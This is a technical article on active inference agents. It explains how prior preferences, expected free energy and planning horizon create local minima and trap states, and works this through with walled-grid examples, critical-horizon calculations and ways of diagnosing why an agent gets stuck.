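# Local minima in active inference: how prior preferences and search depth keep an agent out of trap states

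## How an active inference agent represents goals and chooses actions

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and decision-making. Karl Friston and others developed it in neuroscience from the free-energy principle, the idea that living things persist by keeping their sensations close to what they predict. Researchers now also use it to build artificial agents, including robots and programs that navigate mazes. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, which it uses to work out where it is and to predict the results of each available plan. Its goals are another probability distribution, called the prior preferences, which gives high probability to whatever the designer wants the agent to seek. The agent favours plans whose predicted results resemble that distribution.

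An active inference agent can get stuck in a state that is not its goal if that state scores better than every other state within reach of its planning. Such a state is a local minimum, because lower scores are better in active inference. Whether one exists depends on the agent's preferences, the formula that scores its plans, and how many steps ahead it looks.

### The decision process

Most of the relevant experiments use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each time step, the world is in one of a finite number of states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent's observations may give incomplete information about the state. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, used the example of a three-by-three grid with no obstacles. The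 agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the agent has four possible moves.

By convention, four letters describe the agent's side of such a problem. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) defines three of them, A, B and D, as the parts of the agent's model.

The matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. If a sensor always reports the agent's cell correctly, A is a nine-by-nine matrix with a single 1 in each column. If the sensor sometimes reports a neighbouring cell instead, each column has nonzero probabilities in several rows.

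B gives the probability of each next state for each action, given the current state. For the move "right", the column for the top left cell puts all its probability on the top middle cell. On a slippery floor, some of that probability would go to other cells.

D is the distribution over starting states, with probability 1 on the top left cell if the agent knows where it begins.

C holds the agent's prior preferences. In the grid, it is a list of nine probabilities, usually with the largest on the bottom right cell. Some researchers define C over observations and others over states, and this choice has consequences.

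Torresan and colleagues gave their agents a perfect A, let them learn B from experience, and set C themselves. A, B and D describe what the agent predicts will happen, while C describes where it should end up. Da Costa and colleagues describe preferences as an optimism bias inside the agent's model. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, prefer to keep C outside the model as a separate target distribution. Earlier papers often used P(o) for both the preferences and the model's predictions, which made the two easy to confuse.

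### Two free energies

After an observation, the agent has to infer the present state. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, but in large models the calculation costs too much, so the agent keeps an approximate distribution Q(s) over states and adjusts it to minimise the variational free energy:

$$F = E_Q[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)] = D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s|o)] - \ln P(o)$$

Here $E_Q$ is an average weighted by Q. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The last term, $-\ln P(o)$, is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the observation has a low probability under the model. Because the divergence can't be negative, F is an upper bound on surprise, and *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) defines it that way.

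In a two-cell example, an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in the left or the right cell, and its sensor is correct 80% of the time. The sensor shows "left". If the agent leaves its belief at 50–50, F is 0.92. If it updates to the correct belief, 80–20 in favor of left, F falls to 0.69, which is the surprise of the observation and the lowest value F can take.

Variational free energy concerns an observation that the agent already has. Plans concern observations that have not happened yet, and for them the agent uses a different quantity, the expected free energy, G. The literature calls a plan a policy, meaning a sequence of future actions that the agent scores as a whole. One common form of the score for a single future step is

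$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,C(o)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{E_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts under policy π diverge from its preferences. Ambiguity is the average entropy, or spread, of the observations in the states the policy leads to. It is high when one state can produce many different observations, and zero when every state produces its own observation with certainty. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the ambiguity term draws a simulated forager to food locations because observations there resolve the most uncertainty about the hidden state.

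The same quantity has a second form:

$$G(\pi) = -E_{Q(o|\pi)}[\ln C(o)] - E_{Q(o|\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s|\pi)]\big]$$

The first average is the expected preference value, also called pragmatic or extrinsic value. It is the log preference the agent expects from its future observations. The second average is the information gain, which measures how much the possible observations would change the agent's beliefs about the state, on average. Both terms have a minus sign, so minimising G favours policies that bring preferred observations and policies that give the agent information about the state.

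The two forms agree because information gain is the entropy, or spread, of the predicted observations minus their average entropy once the state is known. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) notes that risk contains the first of these entropies and ambiguity is the second. An agent that must also learn A or B has further terms to subtract, which Torresan and colleagues call novelty terms. They measure how much the agent can expect to learn about the entries of those tables by following a policy.

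Minimising the sum does not guarantee that both parts improve. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that a policy can match the preferences better but gain less information, or the reverse.

### A score without an agreed definition

Unlike variational free energy, expected free energy has no single definition from which every other version follows. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) showed in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that it does not follow from the usual argument that an agent minimising free energy now should also minimise the free energy it expects later. When they extended variational free energy into the future in what they considered the natural way, they got a quantity that discourages exploration. Expected free energy equals that quantity minus the information gain, so its drive to explore comes from subtracting the information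 gain, not from the principle of minimising free energy. They proposed a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between predicted and desired futures and keeps an exploratory term.

Champion and colleagues asked whether a single definition of expected free energy yields four commonly used formulas. Defining it as risk over observations plus ambiguity yields all four (two of them only as upper bounds), provided that the preferences use the same A as the model, but no one has rigorously justified this definition. Defining it as risk over states plus ambiguity has a justification but yields only two of the formulas. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also warns against treating the two kinds of risk as interchangeable. A newer derivation, which *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free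 Energy Minimization* (2025) builds on, recovers expected free energy from an ordinary variational free energy by adding to the model a prior for preferences and special priors that reward information. This still adds the exploratory drive by hand, though more cleanly, as part of the model's priors.

Two agents that both "minimise expected free energy" may therefore rank the same plans differently. But in a grid where the agent always sees its own cell, A is an identity matrix, ambiguity is zero, and all four formulas coincide.

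### From scores to preferences, and from preferences to actions

A designer usually starts with a score for each place, such as minus its distance from the goal, and has to turn the scores into probabilities. The softmax function does this. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$C(o) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(o))}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\beta\, U(o'))}$$

U is the score, and the precision β sets how sharply the distribution concentrates on its most probable values. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the distribution unchanged.

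In the three-by-three grid, U for each cell is minus the number of moves from that cell to the goal. When β is 1, the goal cell gets a probability of 0.44, each of its two neighbours 0.16, and the starting corner 0.008. When β is 3, the goal gets 0.90 and each neighbour 0.045. When β is 0, every cell gets one ninth, so the agent has no goal.

In a one-step example, the agent's sensor can show green for the goal, grey for plain floor or red for a pit, and the designer scores these observations 2, 1 and 0. At a precision of 1, the softmax converts the scores into preferences of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Moving down always takes the agent to plain floor, where the sensor always shows grey. Moving right takes it onto ice, where it slides into the goal with probability 0.4 or into the pit with probability 0.6. At the goal and in the pit, the sensor shows the correct colour with probability 0.9 and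 otherwise swaps green and red.

Moving down has no ambiguity and a risk of −ln 0.245, or 1.408. If it moves right, the agent expects green with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, and red with probability 0.58. The risk of moving right is therefore 0.42 ln(0.42/0.665) + 0.58 ln(0.58/0.090), or 0.887, and the noisy sensor adds an ambiguity of 0.325.

| | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1.408 | 0.887 |
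| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.325 |
| Expected free energy, precision 1 | 1.408 | 1.212 |
| Minus the expected preference value | 1.408 | 1.568 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.355 |
| Expected free energy, precision 3 | 3.051 | 3.176 |

The agent chooses the gamble on the ice, although its average score (0.84) is lower than that of the plain floor (1). The second form of the formula shows why. Moving right is worse by 0.16 on preferences, but it brings an information gain of 0.355, because the sensor would tell the agent whether it had slid into the goal or the pit. This is a rather odd thing to reward, since the move itself creates the uncertainty that the sensor resolves. At a precision of 3, the gap in preferences triples to 0.48 while the information gain stays the same, so the agent chooses the safe move. The precision of the preferences therefore also sets how much average score the agent will give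 up for information.

A second softmax turns the policy scores G into probabilities proportional to exp(−γG), where γ is another precision. With γ at 1 and the preferences at their original precision, the agent moves right with probability 0.55 and down with probability 0.45. With γ at 10, the probability of moving right rises to 0.88. As γ increases, the agent goes from being nearly indifferent between policies whose scores differ by a few tenths to choosing the best-scoring one almost every time.

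For longer plans, the agent adds up G over its planning horizon, the number of future steps over which it scores a policy. Torresan and colleagues also account for how well each policy fits the observations so far, by applying the softmax to −G − F. For each available action, their agents then add up the probabilities of all the policies that use it at the current step, and take the action with the largest total. An action can therefore be chosen because many moderately probable policies share it, even if the most probable policy uses a different one.

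In the grid example, an agent choosing among four moves at each of four steps has 256 possible policies, six of which reach the goal. With eight steps, it would have 65,536. This exponential growth keeps planning horizons short in practice, and short horizons are one of the main reasons agents get stuck. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) explains that the standard score is also limited because it rates fixed sequences of actions and ignores how the agent would change course after seeing something new. Scoring plans recursively removes this limit.

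### The dark room

An active inference agent can choose actions using any prior preferences (C), including useless ones. The standard objection to dropping C and having the agent simply avoid surprise is the dark room problem. A dark, silent room produces the same sensations at every moment, so an agent that only avoided surprise could stay there forever, which animals plainly do not do.

Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the problem in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a 2012 paper written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The physicist (Friston) replies that surprise depends on a model. Sensations in a dark room vary little, but an agent whose model predicts a rich and changing world will find the room very surprising and leave. Some cave animals live in the dark, and their models presumably predict it. *Exploration,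 novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, from 2013, gives the same answer mathematically. The agent minimises the entropy of its states given its model, H[S|m], rather than the entropy H[S] alone, and the model can include innate expectations such as an aversion to dehydration.

If the agent's prior preferences, C, give darkness a probability of 0.01, each dark observation carries 4.6 nats of surprise, compared with 0.7 for an observation with a probability of one half. According to the 2018 paper *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, minimizing free energy without preferences requires only a good fit between the agent's model and its environment. Preferences add the requirement that the agent bring about particular observations.

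The preferences now carry the whole explanation, which is a problem. The information theorist in the 2012 conversation (Thornton) objected that if agents may have any model at all, the claim that they minimise surprise becomes true by definition. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), developed this objection through a comparison with B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed to people who talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. That kind of explanation fits any behaviour, and Sun and Firestone argue that the same is true of the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not linger in them.

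In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argued that goals are predictions which the brain holds with high precision. Some are innate, like those about the state of the body, and others come from habit, parents or peers. Sun and Firestone replied in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what a person desires, so the theory brings back the desires it set out to replace. They also imagined a "Homeostatic Room" where an intravenous drip and a thermostat meet every bodily prediction, and argued that people would still want to leave it.

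A different defence relies on information gain. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that terms rewarding information arise when an agent plans over sequences of actions, and that these terms balance short-run free energy against long-run free energy. Leaving the room raises surprise for a while but lowers it later. Sun and Firestone accept that this would work if dark rooms are only local minima, but they point out that the defenders had not said whether the agent calculates this balance over a day, a lifetime or the history of its species. For an artificial agent, someone sets that period as the planning horizon, and if it is too short, the agent stays in the room.

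The objection seems strong as a criticism of a general theory of the mind, because citing preferences explains little unless there is some independent way to find out what they are. It is much weaker against active inference as a method for building agents, where nobody claims to have discovered C. Torresan and colleagues say the designer must specify C in advance, since active inference agents in general cannot learn what they ought to do, though they note some exceptions. But if the designer gets C wrong, nothing else in the agent will reliably correct the mistake.

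### Preferences and reward

Reinforcement learning, the more common approach to training agents, gives the agent a numerical reward and has it maximise the total. The two approaches are closer than their vocabularies suggest. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write the preferences as a Boltzmann distribution over reward, a form borrowed from statistical physics:

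$$C_\beta(s) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(s))}{\sum_{s'} \exp(\beta R(s'))}$$

This is the softmax from before, with the reward R(s) as the score of each state. Here β, which physicists call the inverse temperature, is the precision of the preferences. Taking logarithms gives −ln C = −βR plus a constant, so the log preference is the reward multiplied by β, up to an added constant.

As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the states with the highest reward. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in this limit the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent takes the one that leaves its future states most varied. They assume that the agent knows how the world works and where the rewards are. Even then, the standard way of choosing actions is guaranteed to be optimal for reward only when the agent plans one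 step ahead.

At an ordinary precision, maximising reward and matching preferred probabilities lead to different behaviour. A reward maximiser would spend all its time in the best state, as Sajid and colleagues observe, whereas an active inference agent aims to visit states in proportion to their preferred probabilities. In the three-colour example at a precision of 1, a plan that is certain to produce green has a risk of 0.41, while a plan that produces green two thirds of the time, and grey or red otherwise in the preferred proportions, has a risk of zero. At a precision of 3, the risk of the certain plan drops to 0.05. This matters to a designer who wants an agent to reach the goal and stay there, because weak preferences can give a lower risk to plans that sometimes leave it.

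Sajid and colleagues suggest that preferences avoid a well-known weakness of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the wrong behaviour from a badly specified reward. They argue this partly on the grounds that an agent can learn its preferences from experience. When a designer specifies the preferences instead, the Boltzmann form gives little reason to expect them to avoid this weakness, because C ranks the states exactly as R does. If R is higher for a dead end than for the cells around it, C gives the dead end a higher probability than those cells at every positive precision, and raising the precision increases the ratio between the probabilities.

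## Recognising a trap and working out how far ahead the agent must look

Whether an agent gets stuck in a dead end that its preferences favour depends on how far ahead it plans. If it looks one step ahead, it compares the dead end only with the neighbouring cells, which all score worse, so it stays. If it looks further, it may find a path to the goal that scores better overall than staying, despite the worse cells along the way. Any definition of a local minimum therefore has to include a planning horizon.

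For a state s and a horizon of H steps, let $G_H^{\text{stay}}(s)$ be the expected free energy of remaining in s throughout, and let $G_H^{\text{leave}}(s)$ be the lowest expected free energy of any policy that leaves s. A state other than the goal is a local minimum at horizon H if staying has the lower score. The critical horizon is the shortest one at which leaving scores better:

$$H^*(s) = \min\{H : G_H^{\text{leave}}(s) < G_H^{\text{stay}}(s)\}$$

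The term comes from *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020), in which a simulated rat stayed behind a barrier of mild shocks until it planned far enough ahead. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Bowman and Grześ, 2021) uses a simpler test for mazes, in which a cell other than the exit is a local minimum if no adjacent cell is closer to the exit. This is the definition above with a horizon of one, except that it also counts ties.

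A trap state is a state that the agent does not leave, or cannot recover from, even though it could have reached a better outcome. A local minimum becomes a trap state when the agent's planning horizon is shorter than the critical horizon and nothing else moves the agent out of it. Some trap states, such as a pit with no way out, are not local minima.

Active inference agents usually plan over short horizons. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a common routine in which the agent scores policies over a few steps, samples one action, carries it out and then scores the policies again. An agent with a horizon of five therefore always looks five steps ahead of its current position, however long the episode is. If five steps are too few at some cell, they will be too few every time the agent replans there.

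### A walled grid, worked through

Suppose an agent starts at (0,0) in a 3 by 3 grid and the exit is at (2,0). Walls fill (1,0) and (1,1). The agent always knows which cell it is in, and it can move up, down, left or right or stay put. Moving into a wall or off the grid has no effect. The designer sets each cell's penalty to its Manhattan distance from the exit, which is the number of moves needed to reach the exit if there were no walls.

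| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| y = 1 | 3 | wall | 1 |
| y = 0 | 2 (start) | wall | 0 (exit) |

Staying at the start costs 2 per step. The only way out goes up the left side, across the top and down the right side, through cells that cost 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent adds up the costs over its planning horizon.

| Planning horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
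|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cell reached at this step | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summed cost of leaving | 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Summed cost of staying | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Leaving minus staying | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The critical horizon is seven steps, although the exit is only six steps away. An agent with a horizon of six can foresee reaching the exit but still prefers to stay in the trap, because that horizon leaves too little time at the exit to make up for the detour. Stepping out and coming straight back is also worse than staying, since the total penalty over two steps is 5 instead of 4.

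The last row of the table gives the depth of the trap. It peaks at 4, so an agent with a horizon of three or four has the strongest reason to stay. Looking slightly further ahead therefore makes leaving seem worse at first.

When the exit has zero cost, the total cost of leaving stops growing once the agent reaches it, while staying adds a cost c at every step. If the whole route has a total cost S, the critical horizon is therefore the smallest whole number greater than S/c, provided that number is at least the length of the route. Here S/c is 13/2, so the critical horizon is 7. If the start had a cost of 1 instead of 2 and the detour's total cost were still 13, the critical horizon would be 14. Cells that look nearer to the goal have a lower cost, so the agent must look further ahead to leave them.

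Each cell along the route has its own threshold, because an agent that has set out can still turn back. At (0,1), the agent needs a horizon of at least six to prefer continuing over returning to the start. At (0,2) the threshold is three, and at (1,2) it is one. So an agent with a horizon of six never leaves the start, but it reaches the exit if it begins one cell higher. The success rate in a maze with local minima therefore depends partly on where the agent begins.

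The critical horizon also depends on which steps count. Friston and colleagues' older form of expected free energy scores the final step of a policy, while their newer, recursive form adds up the steps. If only the last step counts, the agent compares a score of 2 for staying with the score of the cell it would reach by leaving. These tie at a horizon of four, but at five the agent reaches a cell with a lower, and so better, score of 1, so the critical horizon is 5. The advantage is limited, because at a horizon of seven, waiting one step and then leaving gives the same final score as leaving at once. This tie comes back every time the agent replans, so it might never leave, depending on how it breaks ties.

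Classical planning, where programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal, has a related measure. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) defines the exit distance of a state as the number of steps to the nearest state that looks equally good and has a better neighbour. For (0,0) that state is (2,2), four steps away. One more step reaches a better cell, which gives the horizon of 5 under the last-step score. The exit distance ignores how bad the cells on the way are, so it understates the horizon needed by an agent that sums its scores over the whole path.

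### What precision changes

If the designer uses a softmax to turn the costs in the walled grid into preferences, the score of each step is the precision β times the cost of the cell, plus a constant. Da Costa and colleagues show that the same holds for the total over a whole trajectory, so the constant cancels when the agent compares policies of equal length. Leaving is therefore worse than staying by β at a horizon of six, and better by β at seven. Making the preferences ten times as precise makes the trap ten times as deep but doesn't change the critical horizon.

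Low precision lets the agent leave the trap by accident. If it plans one step ahead and samples its action from a softmax of the scores with precision 1, four of its five actions keep it at the start, at a cost of 2, and the fifth moves it up to (0,1), at a cost of 3. It moves up on 1.2% of steps with β at 3, 8.4% with β at 1, and 18% with β at 0.1. It is then likely to fall back from (0,1), so one accidental step isn't enough. The chance of going up, up and right in three consecutive moves is about 1 in 610 with β at 1 and 1 in 140 with β at 0.1. The exit also has four actions that stay and one that costs 1 more, so the agent steps off the exit exactly as often as it steps off the start.

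The standard way of choosing actions adds up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same action, so the agent can also stay trapped because many poor policies outweigh a few better ones. At a horizon of seven, each action that keeps the agent at the start begins 4,096 sequences that never leave it, because bumping into a wall has the same effect as standing still. Only four sequences take the direct route and then remain at the exit, and their better score makes up for their small number only if the product of the two precisions exceeds about 6.9. At a horizon of eight, about 2.3 is enough. Raising the precision can therefore free this agent without changing the ranking of its policies. A scheme that assumes the agent will choose well at every later step doesn't have this problem.

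The multiplication rule also fails when policies differ in information gain, as in the earlier choice between plain floor and ice. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) show in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* that choosing the scale of the preferences is equivalent to choosing the weight of an exploration bonus. Ambiguity need not cause the same problem. In the mazes of Champion and colleagues, observations are equally noisy in every cell, so ambiguity adds the same amount to every policy.

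### Why agents get stuck

The trap in the walled grid comes from the distance measure. Manhattan distance ignores walls, so it puts the start two moves from the exit when the walk takes six. If the designer used walking distance instead, the start would be the least preferred cell on the route, and an agent looking one step ahead would leave it.

A costly barrier can produce the same table of sums even when the preferences are correct. Friston and colleagues simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one upper arm and a punishment in the other. A cue in the lower arm showed which was which, with 95% reliability. The reward had a cost of −2 and the punishment a cost of 2. When visiting the cue had no cost, rats planning one or two moves ahead both visited it. When the visit had a cost of 1, the rat planning one move ahead stayed in the centre and learned nothing. The rat planning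 two moves ahead still visited the cue, and after about 12 trials it went directly to the reward. On preferences alone, checking the cue and then following it has an average cost of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 over two moves, compared with 0 for waiting. If the designer wants the agent to avoid the unpleasant cell where it can, removing that cell's cost would misstate the goal, and a longer horizon is the better remedy.

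Other traps lie at the end of a path that looks good at first. Suppose that at a fork, the left path carries penalties of 1, 1 and then 4 at every later step, while the right path carries penalties of 2, 2 and then 0 at every later step. Over two steps the left path is better, with a total penalty of 2 against 4, but over three steps the right path is better, with 4 against 6. The agent has to look three steps ahead while it is still at the fork, because it cannot return from the left path. Champion and colleagues built their deep reward environment on this principle.

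In classical planning, a dead end is a state from which no path leads to the goal. It is unrecognised if the planner's estimate of the remaining distance is still finite. According to *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*, every region of unrecognised dead ends contains a local minimum from which the exit distance is infinite, provided that the estimate is zero only at the goal. No horizon helps an agent that has stopped there, but a longer one might have helped several moves earlier, so examining only the place where the agent stopped can be misleading.

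An agent can also get stuck when it prefers all outcomes within its horizon equally. Nuijten and de Vries trained agents to swing up a pendulum, drive a car out of a valley and swing a two-link arm, with preferences that were flat except near the goal. When they removed the terms that reward information, the agents stayed near their starting points, because the goal lay beyond the horizon and every simulated plan had the same preference score. In their tenth episode, these agents never reached the goal on any of the three tasks, although random actions sometimes did. Such a state isn't a strict local minimum, because staying scores the same as leaving, so a planner that breaks ties at random may drift away.

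Finally, staying may be the best choice under the stated preferences. If the agent in the walled grid has only six moves left, staying carries a total penalty of 12 and walking to the exit carries 13. A perfect planner would stay, even though it could reach the exit on its last move. This isn't a trap state as defined above, because no better outcome was reachable by the agent's own score, but it looks like one to an observer who only counts arrivals at the exit. Champion and colleagues found a version of this on a simulated frozen lake, where the path that collected the most reward changed with the length of the episode and was never the shortest path to the goal.

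### When the agent is wrong about where it is

All these cases assume that the agent knows its present state. If it doesn't, it may stay put for a reason unrelated to planning. The agent minimises one free energy to form its beliefs and another to choose its actions, so either minimisation can fail while the other works.

Variational free energy can have local minima when the agent approximates its belief as a product of separate beliefs and updates them one at a time, as many implementations do. For example, an agent may be unsure whether it is on the left or the right, and whether map A or map B is correct. Before it looks, it gives a probability of 0.3 to being on the left with map A and 0.7 to being on the right with map B, and rules out the other combinations. Its observation fits both possibilities equally well. If the agent starts out convinced that it is on the left and that map A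 is correct, it can't change either belief alone, because its model rules out the resulting combination. It stays at a free energy of −ln 0.3, or 1.20, although being on the right with map B would give −ln 0.7, or 0.36.

A longer planning horizon does not help an agent that is wrong about its current state, because it would only make longer plans from the wrong starting point. In a small model, one can check for this error by calculating the exact belief with Bayes' rule and comparing it with the agent's. If the two agree, or if the agent sees its state directly, the problem is in the planning or the preferences.

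### Finding the cause

Once the belief is in order, three calculations narrow down the cause.

1. List every cell other than the goal that has no better neighbour. In the walled grid, (0,0) is the only one. On a map with one-way moves, add the forks that lead into regions the agent can't leave.
2. Calculate the critical horizon of each listed cell, with the same scoring rule that the agent uses. The largest value on the list is the horizon that would get the agent out of every local minimum from which leaving ever pays.
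3. Solve the whole problem exactly for the real length of the episode, and see whether the best solution also stays.

Finding the exact solution often takes less computation than it might seem. Backward induction finds the best action in every state for the last move, then uses those values to do the same for the move before, and so on back to the first. Da Costa and colleagues trace the method to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1913. For a 20-move episode in the walled grid, it needs 700 comparisons (seven open cells, five actions and 20 moves), whereas an exhaustive search would have to check about 95 trillion action sequences. Exact solutions are also feasible for much larger problems. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) built complete tables for 155 deterministic versions of Atari games and other standard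 tests, some with tens of millions of states.

Ordinary backward induction over states doesn't work when the score includes information gain, because a step's score then depends on what the agent believes when it gets there. In *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) instead repeat a modified backward induction, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of repetitions. They let the agent's action depend on its state at each step, hold its model fixed and plan over the whole episode. Minimising expected free energy is then a convex problem in the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action, so every local minimum is also a global one. This implies that a trap in such a model comes from a horizon shorter than the episode, a restriction to fixed action sequences, an unfinished calculation or the preferences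 themselves. The result doesn't cover agents that value what they could learn about their model, since the model is fixed while they plan.

If the exact solution leaves the trap and the agent's horizon is below the critical one, the horizon is too short for those preferences, and either the horizon or the preferences could be changed. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest why the horizon may not need to reach the critical length. They define an "effective horizon", roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively if it evaluates what comes afterwards by simulating random actions. In about two thirds of their 155 problems, one step was enough in principle. The later result from Nuijten and de Vries is consistent with this, since random actions found goals beyond their planner's short horizon.

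If the exact solution leaves the trap and the horizon is long enough, but the agent still stays, its search or its rule for choosing actions is at fault. The case where 4,096 sequences together outweigh four is one example. A tree search may also never expand the branch that leads out, and a numerical optimiser may stop too early. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) compared two optimisers on a task where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. At a horizon of 40 steps, Adafactor failed to converge within 3,000 iterations, while Adam reached a stable solution. A longer horizon would probably have made matters worse for Adafactor.

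If the exact solution is also to stay, more search will not help, and the next thing to try is a longer episode. In the walled grid, the best plan changes from staying to leaving when the episode goes from six moves to seven. If staying is still best at every length that matters in practice, the preferences need to change.

Engineers who steer vehicles by repeated short-range planning have run into an extreme form of this. A car can't move sideways, so to correct a small sideways error it has to drive away and come back. *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (2022) examines when squared-error costs fail for such vehicles, meaning that for any horizon there is some starting position from which doing nothing is the single best plan. To shift sideways by a small distance ε, the car has to drive and turn by amounts of about √ε. The squared cost of those movements is about ε, while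 the cost of staying put is only ε² per unit of time, so the critical horizon grows like 1/ε as the car gets closer to its target. Krendelsberger, Krauspenhaar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control*, gave a systematic recipe for costs that avoid the problem: near the target, errors that the car can correct directly are penalised less than errors that require a manoeuvre. For instance, with fourth powers for the forward and turning errors and a square for the sideways error, the manoeuvre and the wait both have a cost of about ε², and the critical horizon no longer grows as the car approaches.

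## Choosing the form of the prior preferences

A designer who changes an agent's preferences instead of its horizon must decide whether the preferences apply to observations or states, how sharply they single out the goal, and whether they stay the same at every time step. The options differ in how much knowledge of the environment they require and how they affect a trap. The walled grid is small enough to calculate these effects exactly. With preferences based on Manhattan distance, an agent there needs a horizon of seven to leave the start.

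### Observations or states

Preferences over observations require the least work from the designer, who only has to specify which sensor readings count as success and doesn't need a map. For preferences over states, the designer has to list the states and judge each one. The two are equivalent if the agent always sees its own cell, but they can differ a lot with a poorer sensor.

In the mazes of *Branching Time Active Inference*, the agent observes only its Manhattan distance from the exit. In the walled grid, such a sensor would read 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 on the way out. An agent that plans one step ahead keeps going only if it prefers each reading to the one before. It would have to prefer 4 to 3 to make its second move and 3 to 4 to make its third, so no preferences over these readings can get it out. Penalising the starting reading of 2 makes things worse, because (2,2), on the far side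 of the wall, has the same reading. If the penalty is above 1, the start stops being a local minimum, but (0,1) and (1,2) both become local minima.

State preferences can assign different costs to those two cells. Suppose the designer adds 1.5 to the cost of the start alone, raising it from 2 to 3.5. A one-step planner now moves up to (0,1), which costs 3, and stops there because the next cell costs 4. Any penalty above 1 has this result. The trap has moved by one cell, but a horizon of four is now enough to leave it. Over three steps, going on from (0,1) and staying both cost 9, but over four steps, going on costs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 and staying costs 12. This single change cuts the longest critical horizon in the grid from seven to four, so an exhaustive planner has to compare 625 action sequences instead of 78,125.

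The designer can keep adjusting the costs. The cost of (0,1) has to rise above 4, and the start's cost has to be higher still, or the agent will step back to the start. Adding 2 to (0,1) and 4 to the start gives costs of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 along the route, which are the true walking distances to the exit. A one-step planner now finds a better cell at every move and reaches the exit in six moves. Champion and colleagues gave their agent state preferences of three strengths in one maze, which reduced the planning it needed, but they point out that a modeller won't always know enough to do this.

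### Combining both kinds of preference

To use both kinds at once, Champion and colleagues score each future step with a cost that adds two divergences. They derive it from the free energy of the expected future, the alternative to expected free energy from Millidge and colleagues, which for one future step is a divergence over observations and states together:

$$D_{KL}[Q(o,s|\pi)\,\|\,C(o,s)]$$

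The derivation assumes that observations and states are independent, both in the agent's predictions and in its preferences:

$$Q(o,s|\pi) = Q(o|\pi)\,Q(s|\pi), \qquad C(o,s) = C_O(o)\,C_S(s)$$

The divergence is the average of ln Q(o,s|π) − ln C(o,s). Under these assumptions each logarithm splits into a part for observations and a part for states, and collecting the parts gives the combined cost:

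$$D_{KL}[Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,C_O(o)] + D_{KL}[Q(s|\pi)\,\|\,C_S(s)]$$

Independent predictions would mean that observations reveal nothing about the state, which is false for any useful sensor. Without that assumption, the sum has a third term, the information gain, with a plus sign. The exact version would therefore penalise plans for being informative, so dropping the term may be an improvement. If the agent knows where it is and the results of its moves are certain, the information gain is zero and the assumption does no harm. Independent preferences have a different drawback, which is that the desired distribution includes combinations that can't occur, such as standing at the exit while the sensor reads 5.

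The combined cost also has no ambiguity term, so it lacks the usual penalty on places where the sensor is unreliable. Uniform state preferences can bias the choice of plan. With n states, the second divergence becomes ln n minus the entropy of the predicted states, so the cost is lower for plans that leave the agent's future position uncertain. On a slippery floor, this would draw the agent towards the slippery cells.

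In the walled grid, where moves are deterministic, the combined cost of a cell is the sum of its observation cost and its state cost. The observation preferences can supply the Manhattan distance, and the state preferences can add the corrections of 4 and 2 for the two cells behind the wall.

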